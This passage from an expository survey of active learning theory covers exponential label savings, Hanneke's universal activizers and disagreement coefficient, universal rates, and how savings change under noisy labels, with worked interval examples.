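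Many classes also contain classifiers with large boundaries. Balcan and colleagues split such a class by putting the classifiers whose boundary has probability zero into one subclass and sorting the rest into narrow bands by the probability of their boundary. Within each band, they recompute the boundaries using only the classifiers in that band, then repeat the process.

When targets can have at most two intervals, those with exactly two form the first subclass. The rest form one band because their boundary is the whole line, since an extra interval or a gap could be anywhere. Within that band, the boundary of a single interval is only its two ends, so single intervals form one subclass and the empty interval forms another by itself.

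This process stops after at most d rounds, where d is the VC dimension. If it went further, some classifier would have close rivals at each of d + 1 levels, with boundaries that overlap because each band is narrow. We could then choose d + 1 points, one for each level, and flip the label of any one of them with a change to the classifier too small to affect the other labels. The class could therefore label those d + 1 points in every possible way, which contradicts its VC dimension being d.

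There may be infinitely many subclasses, but they can be put in a list, so every target has a fixed position i and the factor 4i² stays constant as ε shrinks. The aggregation algorithm includes two rounds of comparisons, each of which may double the error, which is why the theorem uses ε/4.

### What the learner is missing

By Theorem 9, whenever a problem allows exponential savings, the class splits into subclasses that can each be learned exponentially fast with a certificate. The number of labels needed for a target f is then at most γ times a power of log(1/(εδ)), where γ and the power may depend on f. Balcan and colleagues let the i-th subclass contain the targets for which γ and the power are both at most i. A learner that knows the target is in this subclass can calculate how many labels are enough for any ε. It can also calculate, from the number of labels it has used, how large its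 error could still be. This certificate requires no further labels, only knowledge of which subclass the target is in.

For example, suppose a learner knows that the target interval is either empty or at least 0.1 wide. If 29 random labels are all −1, it can certify with 95% confidence that the interval is empty. Without this knowledge, it would need about 900 labels for an error of 0.001. But the 29 labels cannot confirm the assumption itself, since an interval of width 0.002 would also produce 29 −1s about 94% of the time.

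Theorem 9 doesn't help much in finding a split, because its proof starts from a learner that already achieves the exponential savings. It is more practical to separate the targets that are easy to certify from those that are hard, but one separation may not be enough. When targets have at most two intervals, the hard group contains the single intervals and the empty interval, and the empty interval is still hard within that group. Repeating the separation solves this case and all the other examples of exponential savings in the 2008 paper, but Balcan and colleagues have no proof that it always works.

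They also connect their splits to Dasgupta's earlier question of whether an active learner could look at the unlabelled data and place bets on certain hypotheses. The order of the subclasses works like a set of bets, since the first subclass gets 1/4 of the label budget and the tenth gets 1/400.

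## Can one procedure improve every passive learner on every data distribution?

The 2008 theorem gives a different active learner for each data distribution, and you have to know the distribution to build one. The construction sorts classifiers by the probability of their boundaries and treats a probability of exactly zero as a separate case, but a sample can only show that a probability is small. According to Hanneke, replacing these calculations with estimates from data does not remove the problem. He wanted a method that doesn't require knowing the distribution, since people who need labels rarely know it.

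In 2012, Hanneke published a single procedure that turns any passive learner for a class of finite VC dimension into an active learner that eventually needs far fewer labels. This holds for every target and distribution, apart from some trivial cases. The procedure needs no information about the distribution beyond a supply of unlabelled examples.

### What an activizer has to do

The procedure uses the passive learner as a black box, giving it labelled examples and getting back a classifier. Hanneke chose this approach because researchers have spent decades building good passive learners, and a procedure that improves any of them also improves every guarantee proved for them.

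Write Λₚ for the label complexity of the passive learner and Λₐ for that of the active learner built from it. The procedure is an activizer for that passive learner if, for every target f in the class and every distribution P that together make a nontrivial problem, there is a constant c ≥ 1 such that

Λₐ(cε, f, P) = o(Λₚ(ε, f, P)).

It is a universal activizer for the class if this holds for every passive learner.

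A problem is nontrivial if Λₚ(ε, f, P) is finite for every ε > 0 and grows faster than every power of log(1/ε). The finiteness condition excludes passive learners that never reach the desired error. Hanneke notes that running a second, more reliable learner alongside the first and choosing between the two could remove the need for this condition.

The growth condition excludes problems that the passive learner already solves with few labels. On these, the active learner may do slightly worse, because it uses labels on tests that can fail. Hanneke's label complexity is based on expected error, so the chance of failure has to shrink along with ε, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels. If we instead allow a fixed chance of failure δ, as the 2008 paper does, the number of labels needed for the tests no longer grows as ε shrinks, and "nontrivial" can mean that Λₚ grows without limit.

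The constant c, like the 4 in the 2008 theorem, allows for the accuracy that the active learner loses, for instance when its last step picks a classifier with twice the error of the best candidate. Hanneke's proofs give c = 3, and more careful versions give any c above 1, but he left open whether c can equal 1. The difference would matter only for an extremely slow learner, such as one that needs 2^(1/ε) labels, where cutting the error to a third cubes the number of labels.

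### Labelling only where the classifiers disagree

Hanneke starts with a stripped-down version of CAL, which he calls Meta-Algorithm 0. With a budget of n labels, it works like this:

1. Request the labels of n/2 random examples, and let V be the set of classifiers that fit them all.
2. Estimate the probability of V's region of disagreement from n² unlabelled examples. The estimate Δ is twice the share of them that fall in the region, or 4/n if that is larger.
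3. Go through n/(4Δ) new examples. Request the label of each one inside the region, and infer the label of each one outside it.
4. Train the passive learner on the examples from step 3.

As in CAL, all the labels in step 3 are correct. The number n/(4Δ) is small enough that the learner is very unlikely to run out of labels. The passive learner doesn't get the labels from step 1, so its training examples are an ordinary random sample. This matters because the procedure has to work for any passive learner, and some may not work with other kinds of samples.

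For thresholds with evenly spread data and a budget of 1,500 labels, the first 750 labels leave a gap of about 0.0027 around the target, so Δ is about 0.0053. Step 3 then covers about 70,000 examples and requests the labels of fewer than 200. Doubling the budget halves the gap and gives the passive learner four times as many examples. The active learner therefore needs roughly the square root of the number of labels that the passive learner needs, apart from a logarithmic factor, though binary search needs far fewer.

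### The disagreement core

Whether Meta-Algorithm 0 works depends on what happens to the region of disagreement as V shrinks. Let B(f, r) be the set of classifiers in the class that differ from f with probability at most r, and let DIS stand for the region of disagreement of a set of classifiers. The disagreement core of f is

∂f = lim DIS(B(f, r)) as r → 0.

Balcan and colleagues called this the boundary. With evenly spread data, the boundary of an interval of positive width is its two endpoints, but the boundary of the empty interval is the whole line.

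Theorem 5 of Hanneke's paper states that, for a class of finite VC dimension, Meta-Algorithm 0 is a universal activizer if and only if every target's core has probability zero under every distribution.

The condition is enough for the same reason as in the easy case of the 2008 proof. The region of disagreement shrinks towards the core, so Δ goes to zero and the number of training examples, n/(4Δ), grows faster than n.

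To see why it is necessary, take a point x in the core. For every r > 0, some classifier within r of the target mislabels x. The chance that 750 random labels contradict this classifier is at most 750r, which is less than one in a million if r is one in a billion. Since r can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of labels removes x from the region of disagreement. If the core has probability 0.2, Δ settles at about 0.4, and the passive learner gets about 0.6n examples however large n is.

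When the target is the empty interval, the core has probability 1. With a budget of 1,500, the first 750 labels are all −1, but a tiny interval still fits between any two of those points, so the region of disagreement is everything except the 750 points. The estimate Δ is 2, and step 3 covers only 187 examples, and the expert must label all of them.

Suppose the passive learner returns the widest interval that fits its labels. When all the labels are −1, this interval fills the largest gap between the labeled points. Its average error is about 0.0053 with 1,500 random labels, but about 0.031 with the 187 examples it gets from Meta-Algorithm 0, so the procedure makes this learner's error about six times larger. A larger budget doesn't fix this, because the learner always gets only an eighth of it.

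A better passive learner would correctly return the empty interval, but a universal activizer has to improve bad learners too. Hanneke's proof even includes a learner designed around one target. Given m examples, it returns the exact opposite of the target with probability 1/m and the target otherwise. Its expected error is 1/m, so the only way to improve it is to give it more examples. The definition of a universal activizer covers this learner, even though nobody could use it in practice.

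If there are only countably many possible examples, the core always has probability zero, because classifiers that differ from the target on less than p of the data must all correctly label any example with probability p. This result technically covers any data stored on a computer. But when the target is the empty interval on an evenly spread grid, the region of disagreement shrinks noticeably only after the learner has labelled a good share of the grid.

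Most classes of VC dimension 1 also meet the condition. Hanneke says one can construct a distribution that imitates the interval problem for most other classes. For some classes of VC dimension 2, there is even a distribution under which every classifier has a core of positive probability, so the problem isn't limited to a few degenerate targets.

### Inferring labels from a false assumption

When the core has positive probability, the classifiers in V never agree on enough labels, but those in a subset of V may. Hanneke takes an unlabelled point s in the core and splits V into the classifiers that label s as +1 and those that label it as −1. Because s is in the core, both subsets contain classifiers arbitrarily close to the target.

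If all the classifiers in one half agree on the label of another point x, that label is almost certainly right. That half contains classifiers with arbitrarily small error rates. For the shared label to be wrong, all of them would have to be wrong about x, and the probability of drawing such an x is zero.

For example, suppose the target is the empty interval and the learner has seen 500 labels, all −1. It picks s = 0.6, and the nearest labelled points are 0.599 and 0.601. Any interval in V that contains 0.6 must fit between those two points, so every classifier in V that labels 0.6 as +1 labels 0.3 as −1. The learner infers that 0.3 is −1, which is correct even though the inference relies on the false assumption that 0.6 is +1. The learner could not have inferred this label from V as a whole, because V also contains a tiny interval around 0.3.

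If the classifiers within each half still disagree on a large part of the data, the learner can pick a second point and split V into four, and so on. A set of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can label those points in every possible way. A point x is in V's region of disagreement exactly when V shatters {x}, and it is in the region of disagreement of both halves exactly when V shatters {s, x}. The splitting has to end because a class of VC dimension d can't shatter any set of d + 1 points.

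### Meta-Algorithm 1

Hanneke turned this idea into Meta-Algorithm 1:

1. Request the labels of n/3 random examples, and let V be the set of classifiers that fit them.
2. For each k from 1 to d + 1, build a separate training set from new examples. For each new example x, draw many random sets of k − 1 unlabelled points and keep the ones that V shatters. If V still shatters at least half of them after x is added, request the label of x.
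3. Otherwise, infer the label by a vote. A set votes for −1 if V could no longer shatter it with x labelled +1, and for +1 if V could no longer shatter it with x labelled −1. The label with more votes wins.
4. Train the passive learner on each of the d + 1 training sets.
5. Use the remaining n/3 labels to choose one of the resulting classifiers by pairwise comparison.

The training set for k has n/(6 × 2ᵏ × Δₖ) examples, where Δₖ is a slightly cautious estimate of how often step 2 requests a label. When k = 1, the random sets are empty, and the learner requests labels exactly where the classifiers in V disagree, as in Meta-Algorithm 0. For larger k, the learner uses many sets because any one set might not come from the right part of the space.

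### The empty interval at k = 2

With a budget of 1,500 and the empty interval as the target, the first 500 labels are all −1. As before, the k = 1 round requests the label of every example and produces a training set of only 124 examples.

In the k = 2 round, each random set is a single point s. V shatters {s}, because it contains a tiny interval around s as well as intervals elsewhere. Now take a new example x. The gap between labelled points that contains x has an average length of about 0.004, so about 99.6% of the points s are in other gaps. For each of those:

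- No interval in V contains both s and x, because there is a point labelled −1 between them. V doesn't shatter {s, x}, so this set counts in favour of inferring the label.
- If x were +1, the interval would have to lie in x's gap, and s could only be −1. V could no longer shatter {s}, so the set votes for −1.
- If x were −1, s could still have either label, so the set doesn't vote for +1.

The learner therefore labels x as −1 by an overwhelming majority. It does the same for all the other examples in this round, correctly and without requesting any labels. The only limit on the size of the training set is the precision of Δ₂, which by definition is at least 2/500, or 0.004, and this allows 15,625 examples.

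With this many examples, the learner that returns the widest interval has an average error of about 0.00065, compared with 0.0053 from 1,500 random labels. With a budget of 3,000 labels, the training set grows to 62,500 examples and the two errors fall to about 0.00019 and 0.0029, so the advantage grows from a factor of 8 to a factor of 15. The final comparison may halve the advantage.

The same reasoning works for unions of at most two intervals when the target is the single interval from 0.2 to 0.5. A classifier in V can add one tiny interval to the target or cut one tiny gap in it, but not both. V therefore shatters almost any single point s, but not {s, x} if labelled points separate s, x and the ends of the target. Giving x the wrong label would use up the spare interval and leave only one possible label for s, so the vote goes to the correct label whether x is inside or outside the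 target. The learner still requests labels close to 0.2 and 0.5, which it needs to locate the ends of the target. In general, if the class allows i intervals and the target has j, the right value of k is i − j + 1.

### Why the learner tries every k

If k is too small, the learner requests too many labels, but if k is too large, it can infer wrong ones. Suppose the class is single intervals and the target runs from 0.2 to 0.5, for which k = 1 is right. The first 500 labels leave two short gaps, one around each end of the target, and V shatters points only in these gaps. At k = 2, voting in the wider gap amounts to guessing that the target's end is at the gap's midpoint. Some of the inferred labels there will be wrong, and a passive learner that trains on them will put the end in the wrong place.

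So the learner needs k = 2 if the target is the empty interval and k = 1 if it is the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, but it doesn't know the target. The right value is the smallest k for which the probability that classifiers within distance r of the target shatter k random points goes to zero as r goes to zero. This value is at most d + 1, where d is the VC dimension, so trying every k from 1 to d + 1 is always enough. Unions of two intervals have VC dimension 4, so the learner tries five values.

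### The theorem

Theorem 6 states that Meta-Algorithm 1 is a universal activizer for every class of finite VC dimension. The proof shows that, at the right k, the training set grows faster than n and its labels are very likely to be correct once n is large enough. With probability approaching 1, the final comparison then returns a classifier with at most twice the error of the best candidate.

That last guarantee is weak at small budgets. For single intervals, where the right value is k = 2, Hanneke's bound on the chance of a bad choice doesn't fall below 5% until the total budget reaches about 14,000 labels. So although one value of k could achieve the errors in the example above with 1,500 labels, the theorem doesn't guarantee them at that budget.

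Applying the theorem to the passive algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth gives a single active learner with a label complexity of o(1/ε) for every target in the class and every distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* restates this as an expected error of o(1/n) after n labels.

The proof also covers a target outside the class if classifiers in the class come arbitrarily close to it. For example, if the class contains only thresholds at rational numbers, the result still holds for a threshold at 1/√2.

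### What the inferred labels depend on

Every label that Meta-Algorithm 0 infers is correct at any budget, but the labels that Meta-Algorithm 1 infers are reliable only once the budget passes a threshold that depends on the target and the distribution.

The argument for splitting V assumed that s was in the target's core, which the learner can't compute because it doesn't know the target. It can only check what V shatters, and V may shatter a set with the help of classifiers far from the target that the labels haven't ruled out yet. Such sets can vote for the wrong label. As V shrinks around the target, their share goes to zero, and Hanneke proves that they eventually can't win the vote. But the learner can't tell whether it has reached that point.

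Suppose the target is the interval from 0.700 to 0.702, and the budget is again 1,500. About 37% of the time, none of the first 500 randomly drawn examples falls in the interval. The learner then sees only −1 labels, as it would if the target were the empty interval, so in the k = 2 round it labels all 15,625 examples as −1 and gets about 31 of them wrong. Meta-Algorithm 0 would never make this mistake, because it requests the label of any new example that lands in the interval.

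Meta-Algorithm 1 in effect assumes that the target isn't a narrow interval it has missed. For any fixed target, this assumption becomes safe as the budget grows. If the interval has width 0.002, about 1,500 random labels are enough to find it 95% of the time, which takes a budget of about 4,500. But at every budget, the assumption is still unsafe for some narrower intervals.

This is why the learner can save labels without being able to prove how low its error is. If the target is the empty interval, 500 random labels can rule out only intervals wider than about 0.006, with 95% confidence. At k = 2, the widest-interval learner's classifier has an average error of about 0.00065, roughly nine times smaller. At a budget of 3,000, the random labels can rule out intervals wider than about 0.003, while the average error is about 0.00019, or 16 times smaller. The ratio between the error bound these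 labels can prove and the learner's actual error therefore grows with the budget.

### Running time

As with CAL, the learner can work with V by fitting classifiers to trial labels. To test whether V shatters a set of k points, it tries all 2ᵏ labellings and checks whether some classifier fits each one along with the labels it already has. Hanneke shows that if each check takes polynomial time, everything before the passive learner's training and the final comparison takes time polynomial in d and n. The factor 2ᵏ doesn't break this bound, because when it is too large, the training set for that k would be empty and the learner can skip that k.

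A polynomial-time procedure can still be very slow. With the estimates Hanneke uses in his proof, the learner draws m³ random sets to decide about the m-th example. In the k = 2 round above, that is about 125 million sets for the first example and 4 trillion for the last, or about 17 quadrillion in total. He says other estimates would work, including a more elegant one, but with that one the learner wouldn't know in advance how many unlabelled examples it needs. For intervals, one could measure the gaps instead of sampling.

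The running time of the final comparison is harder to bound because the procedure must search for points on which two nearly identical classifiers differ. The o(1/ε) result still holds if the search stops early. The full theorem requires a search limit that depends on how small the candidates' errors might be, and for some passive learners that limit could be exponentially large. Hanneke left open whether an efficient universal activizer always exists, even when the passive learner and the fitting of classifiers are both efficient.

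Hanneke also asked how many batches of labels a universal activizer needs. Meta-Algorithm 1 requests its labels in three batches, one to shrink V, one to build the training sets and one to compare the results. Batching is convenient when the expert would rather label many examples at once than one at a time. One batch is never enough. Two are enough for classes in which Meta-Algorithm 0 works, but he didn't know whether they are enough for every class.

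## How large are the savings, and when do they begin?

Hanneke's theorem guarantees that the active learner eventually needs less than any fixed fraction of the passive learner's labels, but it doesn't specify how large the saving is at a particular error or at what label budget it begins. For many problems with evenly spread data, the saving is exponential, and a number called the disagreement coefficient gives a rough idea of when it begins.

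### The disagreement coefficient

As before, B(f, r) is the set of classifiers that differ from the target f on at most a share r of the data, and DIS is the region where the members of a set disagree. Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient in 2007:

θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(DIS(B(f, r))) / r.

The disagreement coefficient θ measures the share of the data on which classifiers within distance r of the target disagree, relative to r. If the data is evenly spread, thresholds within r of the target disagree only on points within r of it. Those points make up a share 2r of the data, so θ is 2.

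For a target interval of width w, the classifiers in B(f, r) differ only around the target's two ends until r exceeds w, and the ratio is at most 4. Once r exceeds w, B(f, r) also contains tiny intervals anywhere on the line, because replacing the target with one of them changes only slightly more than a fraction w of the labels. The region of disagreement is then the whole line, and the ratio is about 1/w. So θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w. For the empty interval, the ratio is 1/r at every r, so θ is infinite.

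The coefficient matters because it determines how many labels CAL requests:

1. Suppose every classifier in the version space is within r of the target. The region of disagreement then has probability at most θr.
2. To get every survivor within r/2, CAL has to go through about d/r random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension.
3. It requests labels only inside the region of disagreement, which makes about θr × d/r = θd requests.
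4. It repeats this about log₂(1/ε) times to get from r = 1 down to ε.

The distance r cancels in step 3, so each halving of the error takes about the same number of labels. In the form of the bound that Balcan and colleagues use, CAL needs at most θd times a power of log(1/(εδ)) labels, including any needed for the certificate. Passive learning needs about d/ε labels. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the savings therefore begin when ε falls below 1/θ, which is roughly the interval's width when the interval is narrow.

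When the coefficient is large, CAL needs many labels, but other learners may not. For example, the empty interval has an infinite coefficient and a label complexity of zero. Hanneke generalized the coefficient to cover such cases, using the probability that classifiers near the target shatter several random points instead of one. An interval of width at most r can contain two random points only if they are within r of each other, which has probability about 2r. With pairs of points, the ratio of this probability to r is therefore about 2 for the empty interval.

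### Flat boundaries on a sphere

Suppose the data are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in k dimensions, and a flat boundary, not necessarily through the centre, separates the +1s from the −1s. Let λ be the share of the data with the rarer label. Balcan and colleagues show that θ is at most a constant times √k/λ.

Their argument starts with a lower bound on how much two such classifiers disagree. If their rarer labels have shares λ and λ′, and the angle between their boundaries is α, they disagree on at least |λ − λ′| of the data and also on at least (2α/π) times the smaller share. A classifier within r of the target therefore has nearly the same share, and its boundary is tilted by at most about r/λ, up to a constant. Such small tilts can change labels only in a band about r/λ wide around the target's boundary. A band of width t contains at most about √k × t of the sphere's surface,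 which gives the bound.

λ is in the denominator because a boundary that cuts off a small cap can tilt a long way without changing many labels. In 100 dimensions, √k/λ is 20 if the labels are evenly split, 1,000 if 1% of the data has the rarer label, and 100,000 if 0.01% does.

For any fixed target with λ above zero, this is a constant, and the label complexity grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Like the empty interval, targets that give all the data the same label go into their own subclass, and the aggregation algorithm handles the rest, so every target allows exponential savings.

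No bound of this kind holds for all targets at once. For any ε, some targets have λ only slightly larger than ε, and Dasgupta's circle shows that any learner needs about 1/ε labels for some of these. Every target still allows savings eventually, but they begin later when λ is smaller.

Exponential savings are possible even when the data are not perfectly even. Balcan and colleagues prove that they remain possible if the distribution changes by at most a constant factor everywhere. A class that allows exponential savings under each of two distributions also allows them under any mixture of the two. This is because a learner that knows the distributions can sort the incoming examples into two streams, run a separate learner on each, and return a classifier close to both results.

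### A problem with smaller savings

Finite VC dimension is not enough for exponential savings. Balcan and colleagues prove this with an infinite tree whose nodes are the examples. The target is an infinite path down from the root, with the nodes on the path labeled +1 and all the others −1. The VC dimension is 1 because a +1 on a node forces a +1 on every node above it, and two nodes can't both be +1 unless one lies below the other.

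The distribution gives all nodes on the same level the same probability. The number of branches grows so fast that a node of probability p has about 1/√p siblings. If the root has half the probability and each level has half as much as the one above, the first levels look like this:

| Level | Children of the +1 node above | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 1 in 1,024 |
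| 3 | 2,048 | 1 in about 4.2 million |
| 4 | about 8.4 million | 1 in about 70 trillion |

Suppose the learner knows the path down to level 2 and must reach an error below 1 in 4.2 million. It has to find the one +1 among 2,048 children, and each label tests only one of them. Querying lower levels doesn't help, because a node there can be +1 only if its ancestor on level 3 is. Unless it guesses luckily, the learner needs on the order of 2,000 labels, which is 1/√ε. Passive learning needs about four million, so the saving is large but not exponential.

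Learning an interval also requires a search like this, but only one. Once the learner has found a positive point, it can locate the endpoints by binary search. In the tree, the learner must begin a new and much longer search on every level, so the number of labels used for searching never stops growing.

With more branches, the lower bound can come as close to 1/ε as we like. For example, it can be of order 1/(ε ln ln(1/ε)), in which case active learning saves a factor of only about 2.6 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 3.3 at ε = 10⁻¹², apart from a constant. The bound can't reach 1/ε itself, because the groups of siblings along the path don't overlap and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The groups' total probabilities must therefore go to zero along the path, so the number of siblings grows more slowly than 1/p. The general guarantee of o(1/ε) is thus the best possible if we assume only finite VC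 dimension.

Lines in a plane and axis-aligned rectangles can reproduce the tree under suitable distributions. Balcan and colleagues call such distributions contrived and expect exponential savings in most natural problems. Their examples support this judgement, but it isn't a theorem because they don't define "natural".

### Uniform and universal rates

On the sphere, exponential savings are possible for each target separately but not for all targets together. These two claims differ in the order of two quantifiers. P now stands for the distribution and the target together, and R(n) is a rate such as 1/n or e⁻ⁿ.

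- A class has uniform rate R if there are a learner and constants C and c such that, for every P, the expected error after n labels is at most C × R(cn).
- It has universal rate R if there is a learner such that, for every P, there are constants C and c for which the same bound holds.

One learner has to work for every P in both definitions. Only the constants change from one P to another in the second.

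The simple learner for intervals shows how much faster the error can fall for a fixed target than in the worst case. If it uses half of its n labels on random points, it misses an interval of width w with probability (1 − w)^(n/2), in which case its error is w. For any fixed w, the expected error w(1 − w)^(n/2) falls exponentially as n grows. But the worst width for a given n is about 2/n, where the expected error is about 0.74/n, so the worst-case expected error falls only as 1/n.

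*A Theory of Universal Learning* argues that the individual curves matter more in practice, because a data source usually stays the same while the learner collects more data, and people measure learning curves on one source at a time. To observe the uniform rate, they would have to repeat the measurement on many sources and keep only the worst result for each sample size. This is a good argument when the learner can keep collecting labels. The uniform bound is more useful to someone who can get exactly 100 labels and knows nothing about the target, since the target may be the worst interval for 100 labels.

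### The four possible rates

*Universal Rates for Active Learning* determines which universal rates are possible. Every concept class falls into one of four cases, depending on which of three kinds of infinite tree it contains. In each tree, the nodes contain examples, the branches assign labels to them, and for every finite path, some classifier in the class fits the labels along it.

- In a Littlestone tree, each node is a single example with two branches, one for each label. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite one, because there is always another point between the highest −1 and the lowest +1. Thresholds on whole numbers don't, because only finitely many whole numbers lie between a −1 and a +1.
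- In a star tree, the nodes on successive levels contain one labelled example, then two, then three, and so on. Each branch flips the label of exactly one example in the node. An infinite star tree is therefore an endless series of longer and longer searches for an odd one out, much like the tree of Balcan and colleagues.
- In a VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), the nodes grow in the same way, but there is a branch for every possible labelling of the examples in the node. A class of finite VC dimension d can't have an infinite one, because it can't label d + 1 examples in every way.

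The table compares the active rates with the passive ones, which *A Theory of Universal Learning* had already worked out.

| The class has | Example | Passive rate | Active rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no infinite Littlestone tree | thresholds on whole numbers | e⁻ⁿ | arbitrarily fast |
| an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite star tree | thresholds or intervals on the real line | 1/n | e⁻ⁿ |
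| an infinite star tree but no infinite VCL tree | flat boundaries in two or more dimensions | 1/n | o(1/n), but arbitrarily close to 1/n |
| an infinite VCL tree | all classifiers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

Active learning improves the rate in every case but the last. "Arbitrarily fast" means that for any rate we choose in advance, some learner achieves it. With thresholds on whole numbers, the learner can find where the labels change within its pool using a fixed number of labels that depends only on the target. After that, it makes errors only on numbers missing from the pool, and a large enough pool makes those errors as rare as we like.

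Intervals are in the exponential row even though their uniform rate is 1/n. Once a path in a star tree labels some point +1, only the interval's two ends remain to be found. Any search for an odd one out can then involve at most four points, so the tree has to stop. Flat boundaries are in the third row because a line can separate any one corner of a convex polygon from the others, however many corners there are.

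To achieve the exponential rate, the learner uses part of its budget to request labels for randomly chosen examples, and from these it infers constraints that rule out long searches. It can then label a huge pool with a number of requests that grows only logarithmically with the pool's size. The constraints are reliable only after the learner has seen enough of these random labels, and the number needed depends on P.

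Unlike Hanneke's theorem, the classification also covers classes of infinite VC dimension. Suppose the examples are divided into blocks of size one, two, three and so on, and the class contains every classifier that labels all examples outside some single block −1. The VC dimension is infinite because the blocks get larger without limit. But a single +1 label identifies the block and leaves only finitely many classifiers, so the class has no infinite Littlestone tree and belongs in the first row.

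### Flat boundaries and the size of the pool

Flat boundaries have an exponential rate on the sphere but a rate barely better than 1/n in the table. Both are correct, because the sphere rate is for the uniform distribution alone, while the table gives the rate that one learner can guarantee under every distribution, including those that reproduce the infinite tree. On the sphere, with a fixed target, the learner's search for the rarer label ends and no new one follows.

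The sphere is not the only easy case. Sharma (2026) proves in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* that the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε) for flat boundaries under any distribution that reaches every part of the space and gives probability zero to every flat surface. The bell-shaped Gaussian distribution is an example. The bound is the same for all these distributions and all targets, so it contains no unknown constant. However, the learner needs an unlimited pool.

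A boundary that cuts off almost no data can still be easy to find, because it splits the points far from the centre much more evenly. For a standard Gaussian in the plane, a line at distance 3 from the centre cuts off only about 1 point in 740. But a third of the points at distance 6 lie beyond the line, so a handful of labels is enough to find one that does. The learner has to look through about 66 million unlabelled examples, though, to find one at distance 6 or more. On the sphere there are no points further out, so Sharma's theorem doesn't apply and Dasgupta's lower bound stands.

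The learner therefore needs fewer labels but more unlabelled examples. Sharma cites an earlier lower bound showing that a learner that uses so few labels on Gaussian data must, for some targets, inspect a pool roughly exponential in 1/ε in size. In three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution covered by Sharma's theorem forces the learner to use at least 1/(10ε) labels, even if the boundary has to pass through the centre.

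Sharma's result doesn't move flat boundaries into the exponential row of the table. The distributions that reproduce the infinite tree put positive probability on single points, and Sharma's result excludes them. It also lets the pool's size depend on the distribution, whereas *Universal Rates for Active Learning* has the learner choose that size from its label budget alone. Sharma's lower bounds don't determine a universal rate either, because the hard distribution changes with ε and the pool. It is an open question how fast the error can fall for one fixed distribution and target when the pool grows only polynomially with the label budget.

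### One budget, three intervals

For most targets the constants are unknown, so the learner can't tell whether the savings have begun. Suppose it has 100 labels for an interval and spends 50 on random points and up to 50 on the two binary searches. A passive learner labels 100 random points and returns the smallest interval that contains all the +1s. Their expected errors depend heavily on the target's width:

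| Width of the target | Chance that 50 random labels miss it | Active error | Passive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.000003 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.0073 | 0.015 |
| 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 |

With the same budget and the same algorithm, active learning reduces the error by a factor of several thousand, by half, or by about a tenth, depending on the interval's width. A width of 0.02 is almost exactly the worst case for 50 random labels. In the 36% of runs that miss the interval, all 50 labels are −1, as they would be if the interval were empty, so the learner can't distinguish the two cases.

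### Is an asymptotic guarantee any use?

One objection to asymptotic results is that people buy a particular number of labels, and a theorem about the limit guarantees nothing at that number. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) similarly criticized earlier work on methods that weight labelled examples differently, because its analysis was asymptotic and gave no bounds for a finite number of labels. They argued that such bounds matter because, without a saving in labels, one might as well use a simpler passive method. Their criticism also applies to the theorems of Balcan and colleagues and of Hanneke, which they were not discussing.

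Hanneke replies with his rule for choosing between learners, which favours one that needs fewer labels for every target and distribution. He compares his label complexity to admissibility as well as consistency. A statistical method is admissible if no other method is at least as good in every case and better in some.

The rule is sound, but the theorem doesn't quite meet its condition. The active learner is guaranteed to need fewer labels only once ε is small enough, and how small depends on the target. Consistency has the same limitation. We have good reason to reject a method that isn't consistent, but many methods are, and we can't use consistency to choose among them when we have 100 labels.

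Still, a user can easily limit the possible loss. The o(1/n) learner in *Universal Rates for Active Learning* gives a fifth of its labels to an ordinary passive learner and includes that learner's classifier in the final comparison. Its error then falls at least as fast as 1/n, up to a constant, even if the active part fails. The user risks only a constant factor, and the saving may be much larger.

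The objection is strongest against the o(1/ε) guarantee alone, which allows the saving to be tiny at every error anyone will need. It is weaker against the exponential results, because their constants often depend on a quantity the user may know something about. A user who is confident that at least 1% of the data has the rarer label can put λ = 0.01 into the bound for the sphere and estimate where the savings should begin. Fifty random labels that are all −1 would not justify that confidence, since a label that rare is absent from 50 random draws about 61% of the time.

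## Do the savings survive noisy labels?

All the savings so far depend on an expert who never makes a mistake and a class that contains the target. If either assumption fails, a single label can make CAL permanently delete the best classifier, and after enough labels CAL may have no classifiers left. Active learning still helps with noisy labels, whatever the class. But unless the noise is limited in some way, the guaranteed saving is a constant factor and doesn't grow as the error shrinks.

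### Error when no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, each example x has a label y that may be partly random, and the error rate of a classifier h is er(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y). The best-in-class error β is the lowest error rate in the class. The learner tries to find a classifier whose excess error, er(h) − β, is at most ε. If the best straight line misclassifies 10% of the data, a learner with ε = 0.01 may return any classifier that misclassifies at most 11%.

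The best-in-class error can be high even if the expert is always right. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* studies this case, in which every example has one correct label but the rule behind the labels may be too complicated for the class. For example, a detailed medical scan may settle whether an abnormality is present, even though no classifier in the chosen class gets every scan right. Passive learning can still need on the order of 1/ε² labels here if two classifiers in the class can differ on infinitely many points, as two thresholds can. A complicated enough pattern looks random to a learner limited to thresholds. The paper suggests that active learning may need far fewer labels in this setting, but leaves the question to future work.

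Hanneke credits the first real progress on agnostic active learning to Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, who published the A² algorithm in 2006. A² works like CAL, except that it deletes a classifier only when that classifier has done worse than another by more than chance could explain, so a few wrong labels can't remove the best one.

### A coin that is almost fair

Suppose the class contains only two classifiers, which disagree on 20% of the data and are both always right on the rest. On the disputed 20%, the labels are independent and each is +1 with the same unknown probability, either 52.5% or 47.5%. The better classifier has an error of 0.095 and the worse one an error of 0.105, so to get an excess error below 0.01, the learner has to determine which probability is correct.

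An active learner can request all its labels in the disputed region, but each label is noisy. Its best strategy is to take the majority label, and it needs about 1,080 labels to be right 95% of the time. A passive learner needs about 5,400, because only a fifth of its examples fall in the disputed region.

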